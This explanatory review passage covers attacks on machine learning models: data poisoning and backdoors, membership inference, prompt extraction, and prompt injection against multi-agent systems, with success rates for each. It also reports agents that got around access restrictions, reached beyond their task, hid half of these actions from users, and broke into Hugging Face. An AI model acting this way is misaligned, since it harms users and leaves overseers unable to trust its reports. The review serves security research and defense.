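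The slant survived further training, but only weakly. When a victim trained a spun general-purpose model to summarize clean articles, 47.6% of the summaries that should have been spun were positive, 6.4 points above normal. When the victim instead started from a spun summarizer and trained it further on clean articles, the difference was 3.6 points, down from 24.1 before that training. A reader would not notice this in any one summary, but it could matter to a politician named in thousands of them. Poisoning the training data had a larger effect, adding 12.5 points, but the attacker had to supply about 80,000 examples, or 28% of the training set.

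Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed a test for spun models. It inserts different names into a set of articles and flags any name that changes the summaries by an unusual amount. The test found the trigger, "Twitter", among 40 company names, but the defender has to guess which names to try.

### Making poisoning more expensive

Most defenses against backdoors require engineers to rebuild their training pipeline to stop attacks they may never face. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) looked for a defense that an ordinary engineer might use. Developers already try many combinations of training settings, such as how far each step moves the parameters, and keep the combination that produces the most accurate model. *Mithridates* adds resistance to backdoors as a second goal of this search.

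Engineers can't know which backdoor an attacker will choose, so the method uses an artificial one that is especially easy to learn, a random pattern covering 5% of the input. A real attacker would have no use for a trigger this large, since an adversarial patch would work just as well. Engineers add the pattern to more and more of the training data and record how well the model learns it. The resistance point is roughly the share of poisoned data at which the backdoor's accuracy is halfway between its minimum and its maximum. Realistic backdoors have smaller or more complex triggers and should need more poisoned data than this.

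On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, the resistance point was 0.006%, or three images. Better settings raised it to 16 images but lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Across five data sets, the search made models 2.5 to 5.3 times as resistant and lowered their accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points. Four more realistic backdoors also needed about three times as much poisoned data as before.

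| Resistance point | Poisoned images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006% (original settings) | 3 | 89.3% |
| 0.032% | 16 | 86.5% |
| 0.056% | 28 | 74.5% |
| 0.624% | 312 | 46.9% |

The search also required training more than 450 models for each task, though developers would train some of these anyway. Settings that keep a model from learning a few poisoned images keep it from learning rare but genuine ones too. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings made the model worse at recognizing cats.

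*Mithridates* deals only with poisoned data and assumes that nobody has tampered with the code or the starting model. In federated learning on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of participants an attacker needed from 4% to 9%. These attackers could change only their data, so they could not send the inflated updates that make model replacement work.

### How many documents does a large model need?

Raising the number of poisoned images an attack needs from three to 16 helps only if the extra images are hard to supply. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that attacks get harder as the amount of data to be compromised grows, and they measure resistance as a share of the training set. By that measure, large language models would seem hard to poison, since even a small percentage of their training text is an enormous amount.

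In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that poisoning a large language model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in any of them, even though the largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the total, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. The number needed also stayed nearly constant when the poisoning took place during later training on a specific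 task.

An attacker could write 250 web pages in a few days, but a developer would still have to collect them and keep them through filtering. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behavior. It is uncertain whether so few documents could teach a model something more useful to an attacker, such as recommending insecure code to one company. The code-completion attack used 800 files, so the number needed might not be much larger, but the models in that attack were tiny by current standards.

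### Can anyone find a backdoor in a finished model?

Someone who downloads a model can't tell how many poisoned documents it was trained on, so they have to examine the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a program called TrojAI to develop software that would quickly and reliably check models for hidden backdoors, also called Trojans, before they went into use. Research teams built detectors, and the organizers tested them in successive rounds on specially prepared models and published the scores.

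One way to detect a backdoor is to look for anomalies in a model's parameters, which AFCEA, a defense trade association, describes as a search for connections that look odd. Another, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct an input pattern that would set off the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how the program began with detection and later put more emphasis on repairing models. The report's main lesson is that security needs defenses at every stage of the supply chain. A clean scan is therefore not enough reason to trust a model of unknown origin.

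### Attacks in real use

People also use the word "backdoor" for ordinary malware packed into a model file. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads the model. Security researchers have found malicious files of this kind on Hugging Face, which hosts models, data sets and code. This malware attacks the computer, and the model's parameters may be clean. Scanners can look for it, and a format that stores only numbers avoids it, but neither precaution helps against a backdoor in the parameters themselves.

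An AI model that OpenAI was testing carried out a serious break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two ways in and how the agent then moved through the company's systems. One entry point was a malicious data set, according to Darth Sahara's *ИИ-агент атаковал Hugging Face* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT. The data set was used to attack Hugging Face's computers rather than to change what a model learned, so this was not data poisoning. The company revoked the compromised keys and began investigating a possible data leak. It is unclear whether the intruder altered any models. Someone with enough access to a platform like this could replace a popular model with a backdoored copy, and users would download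 it from a source they trust.

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using a learned backdoor against a model in real use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that none was publicly known for a production model, and the evidence since then has come from experiments. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, because a good backdoor passes accuracy tests and detectors are unreliable. But criminals may have had little reason to try. They can get passwords immediately with a malicious package or a stolen key, whereas someone who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to collect it, train on it and release the model.

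## Why distrust the outputs of a model that nobody has tampered with?

An attacker who finds poisoning too slow can target a finished model instead. Anyone can send inputs to a model that is open to the public, and anyone with a website can publish text for it to read. Even if nobody tampered with the model's training, its answers can reveal secrets, and they can do damage when other software acts on them.

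### Was this record in the training data?

Shmatikov's work on leaks began slightly before the paper on malicious training code. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked whether someone who already has a record, such as a patient's file, can tell if it was used to train a model. If a hospital trained the model only on people with a certain disease, learning that a patient's file was used reveals that the patient has the disease.

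A model that links symptoms to a disease also lets people guess about patients who never contributed data. Every useful model does this, so Shokri and colleagues didn't count it as a leak. They asked what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

Their attack uses the probabilities that a classifier gives for each label. These often differ for examples the classifier was trained on, usually because it is more confident about them. The attacker first trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, the attacker can use the shadow models' outputs to train a second classifier to predict whether a record was in a model's training data. The attacker then submits the record in question to the target and runs the second classifier on the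 probabilities it returns.

Google and Amazon both sold services that trained models for customers without revealing how. Shokri and colleagues had each service train a model on 10,000 shopping records to sort shoppers into 100 types. They then tested an attack that guesses whether a record was in a model's training data, using equal numbers of training records and new ones, so random guessing would be right half the time. For the median type of shopper, 94% of the records the attack flagged were in the training data of Google's model, compared with 74% for Amazon's model with default settings. The attack also missed very few training records.

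The results varied a great deal from task to task, as these figures for Google's service show.

| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Flagged records that were training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, 2 labels | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping, 2 labels | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping, 10 labels | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping, 50 labels | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
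| Shopping, 100 labels | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital stays | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The attack worked best on models that were much more accurate on their training data than on new data, a fault called overfitting. Developers already measure this gap and try to close it, so they get some warning of this leak from an ordinary accuracy test, which wouldn't reveal a backdoor. But the gap doesn't fully predict the leak, since Google's shopping model leaked more than one of Amazon's that was more overfitted.

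Large language models are harder targets, probably because they are trained on most of their text only once or twice. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than chance. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, got a stronger attack to work, but it needed much more computation and its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. (AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random new one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Models that a company trains further on its own documents leak more. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on such models. A company's documents are also more likely to be confidential than text from the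 public web.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

Companies often build products on a general-purpose language model by writing a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the model reads before each user's message. A competitor who had the prompt could copy the product. Asking the model for the prompt sometimes works, but companies can block such requests. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, showed that someone can reconstruct the prompt from the model's answers to ordinary questions.

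Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to infer a prompt from a set of answers to it. Training on 30,000 prompts, with 64 answers each, took four hours on one graphics processor. Given answers to "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?", the model produced "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto?" To recover system prompts, the researchers needed only four harmless requests, such as asking the target model for 16 situations in which it would be useful.

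The reconstructions scored 96.7 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, against 93.5 for an earlier method that needed the model's next-word probabilities. Only 21% matched the original prompt word for word. High similarity scores are weak evidence of quality, because poor reconstructions also score highly. On prompts that people had shared from ChatGPT, the average was 84.2, yet GPT-4o rated fewer than half of the reconstructions as likely to produce similar answers.

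For system prompts, GPT-4o judged 99% of the reconstructions equivalent to the originals. However, GPT-3.5 had generated both the training and the test prompts. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, the figure was 65.5%. The method also misses instructions that don't affect the answers it works from. If a prompt includes an instruction to change roles when a user types a certain word, the reconstruction will contain only the usual role, much as an accuracy test misses a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues advise users not to put confidential information in a prompt whose outputs are public, and companies not to rely on a prompt's secrecy to protect their products.

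### When other software acts on the output

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as ones that read files, send email or run programs. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that when a user asks an agent to summarize a web page, the model receives the request and the page as, in effect, a single stream of text. This allows prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the page and the model follows them.

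Computer security researchers have long called this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. For instance, a printing service that can open every file on a computer might print a confidential one for a user who isn't allowed to read it. Nobody has tampered with the service, and it does what its programmers intended.

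*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) finds confused deputies in multi-agent systems, where several agents divide a task. In many of these systems, an orchestrator, also a language model, assigns each step to a specialist, such as an agent that reads files or one that runs code. The specialist returns data (the content the user wanted) and status reports on whether the step succeeded and any errors. The orchestrator uses the status reports to choose the next step.

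The models can't reliably tell the two apart, so an attacker can publish a page that looks like an error report and describes a harmful step as the solution. The agent that reads the page passes this on to the orchestrator, which handles it like any other report from its own agents and assigns the harmful step to the agent that runs code.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with four models from OpenAI and Google. They delivered the attack through local files, web pages, images and video. They used three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. The malicious code would have given an attacker remote control of the computer. The table shows how often a malicious web page led a system to run that code.

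| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% |

The attack's headline success rate, averaged across four models, was 45 to 64%. Simple averages of the per-model figures are higher, from 49 to 77%, so the headline rate may understate the problem. The four models were early-2025 systems, and newer ones have since replaced them.

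Triedman and colleagues say that poor safety training of the individual agents is not the root cause. When asked directly to run harmful code, systems using GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never complied. After reading the malicious page, GPT-4o systems ran the code in 58 to 90% of trials. In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to write a malicious script. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

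They also argue that their attack differs from prompt injection, because three older injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. The distinction seems slight, since both attacks hide instructions in content that a model reads. The comparison may show only that the models had become resistant to well-known wording.

Many people run agents in a container, which protects the rest of the computer by sealing them off from it. This helps only in part, because the agents still need some of the user's data inside the container. A malicious web page led Crew AI with GPT-4o to send out personal data in 27% of trials. Triedman and colleagues concluded that agents that read untrusted content and take actions will be unsafe until someone develops a security policy for them, like the rules web browsers use to keep sites apart.

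### Harm without an attacker

In *Agent Meltdowns*, a paper posted in May 2026, Shmatikov and three Cornell colleagues argue that agents can do harm simply by trying too hard to finish a task (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026). They use the term "accidental meltdown" for cases where an agent responds to an ordinary error, such as a missing file, with unsafe behavior that no attacker prompted. The paper's subtitle, "The Road to Hell Is Paved with Helpful Agents", is also the title of a keynote by Shmatikov listed for June 25, 2026, in a security conference program (Stanford, 2026).

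The group ran five agent systems in containers that simulated seven kinds of error. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent did something of medium or high severity, such as getting around an access restriction or contacting a stranger. The agents' final reports to users left out half of these actions. Agents took only one such action in 406 successful runs without an error. Agents that put more effort into reasoning had meltdowns about as often as those that put in less, and some kinds of meltdown were more common in newer and larger OpenAI models.

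In an early trial, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website. It searched the researcher's other projects and read every text file in them, including a safety test that contained requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually got involved.

Every run behind the 64.9% included an error, and often the agent could not have completed the task properly, so the figure does not estimate how often agents do harm in everyday use. Just over half of the runs with errors that used GPT-5, the study's main model, involved a missing web page. The group also relied on a language model to classify the behavior. Its classifications closely matched those of human experts, but a second model confirmed only 82% of the 150 meltdowns it reviewed.

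Still, the result is a problem for any defense that deals only with malicious text. In late 2025 the group proposed one for multi-agent systems, called ControlValve. It uses a language model to generate a control-flow graph, a map of which steps may follow which. Jha and colleagues say it is an open question whether defenses like this can also prevent meltdowns.

### Better models or tighter limits?

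Rescorla recommends designing an agent as if its model were "maximally malicious", so that the damage the agent can do depends mainly on its access. This applies least privilege to what a model can do rather than what it learns, and an operating system can enforce it no matter what the model outputs.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicholas Carlini and others, follows the same approach. Jha and colleagues describe the design as using two language models to limit how much untrusted data can influence the agent's actions.

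Current agents often have more access than they need. Chaudhuri (2025), in *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, reported that they use sensitive information their tasks don't require, and that forbidding this in a system prompt doesn't work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reported cases in which agents damaged or leaked files, and found that 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. But agents often have good reasons to use files outside the project, such as the user's settings, so a strict limit would stop some legitimate work. Limits on access also don't prevent bad advice. In Rescorla's example, a paper contains hidden instructions to give it a good review, and an agent that can only read the paper and write a review can still write a dishonest one.

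In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking legitimate requests. (Eugene Bagdasarian's earlier papers with Shmatikov spell his name Bagdasaryan.) Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent has to establish whether that is true, and looking for hidden instructions won't help. If it ignores all such statements, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

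Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. The agent must act with the same probability, p, in both, so

Pr[agent carries out the attack] + Pr[agent blocks the real request] = p + (1 − p) = 1.

An agent that acts on 10% of such emails falls for 10% of the attacks and blocks 90% of the real requests. The proof doesn't establish that such pairs of situations will always exist. For example, the agent could ask the department head, or the company could require a digital signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can keep inventing new claims, while each check covers only some of them.

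The main evidence for relying on better-trained models comes from tests against known attacks. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated security incidents with five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions that contained untrusted instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found this model hard to fool at first. Their standard emails got it to send an unauthorized message in under 1% of cases.

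They then had another copy of the model write the emails, giving it access to the agent's system prompt and up to three series of 15 attempts. This succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user. They sent the best of these emails unchanged to other models. They also tested how models handled requests that went beyond what the user had authorized, with no attacker present.

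| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails refined against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 63.3% | 92.6% |
| Unauthorized requests, no earlier examples | 29.9% | 36.2% | 32.2% |
| Unauthorized requests, after examples of authorized ones | 7.0% | 24.5% | 24.2% |

Low success rates for known attacks are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can keep trying. The action in the email tests was fairly minor. A real attacker might not get 45 attempts or see the system prompt, but the first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. Extra training to resist prompt injection can also backfire. A Llama model trained this way sent unauthorized replies to 88% of emails that falsely claimed permission, compared with 54% for the original model.

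Resistance to attackers wouldn't prevent accidents either. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, all five models caused more harm without an attacker than with one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker. The models caused no harm with a confirmation step or with software that tracked where data came from. This favors controls outside the model, though an agent is less useful if the user has to approve every step.

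### Trusting the provider

Even if users limit an agent's access, they still have to trust the company that supplies the model. Most people use models on a provider's computers, and Rescorla points out that they can't see what happens there. The provider could misuse their data, lose it in a breach or have to hand it over in a lawsuit, as when a court ordered OpenAI to disclose 20 million chat logs. It could also change the model at any time, even for just one user, or send false answers without running the model. If a user has given an agent passwords or a credit card, a dishonest provider can act in that user's name.

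Some hardware lets a user verify which software is running on a remote machine, and Apple and Meta use it to protect private data. This hardware can't show that a secret model gives correct answers. Running a model locally keeps the data on the user's machine and lets the user test a copy that won't change, but the model could still contain a backdoor.

Rescorla acknowledges that ordinary software raises similar problems, since much of it is closed and even open code is very hard to verify. The draft's answer is to make sure that trustworthy developers offer both hosted and downloadable models. This may be difficult for American and European users with national-security concerns, because the most capable downloadable models come from Chinese companies.
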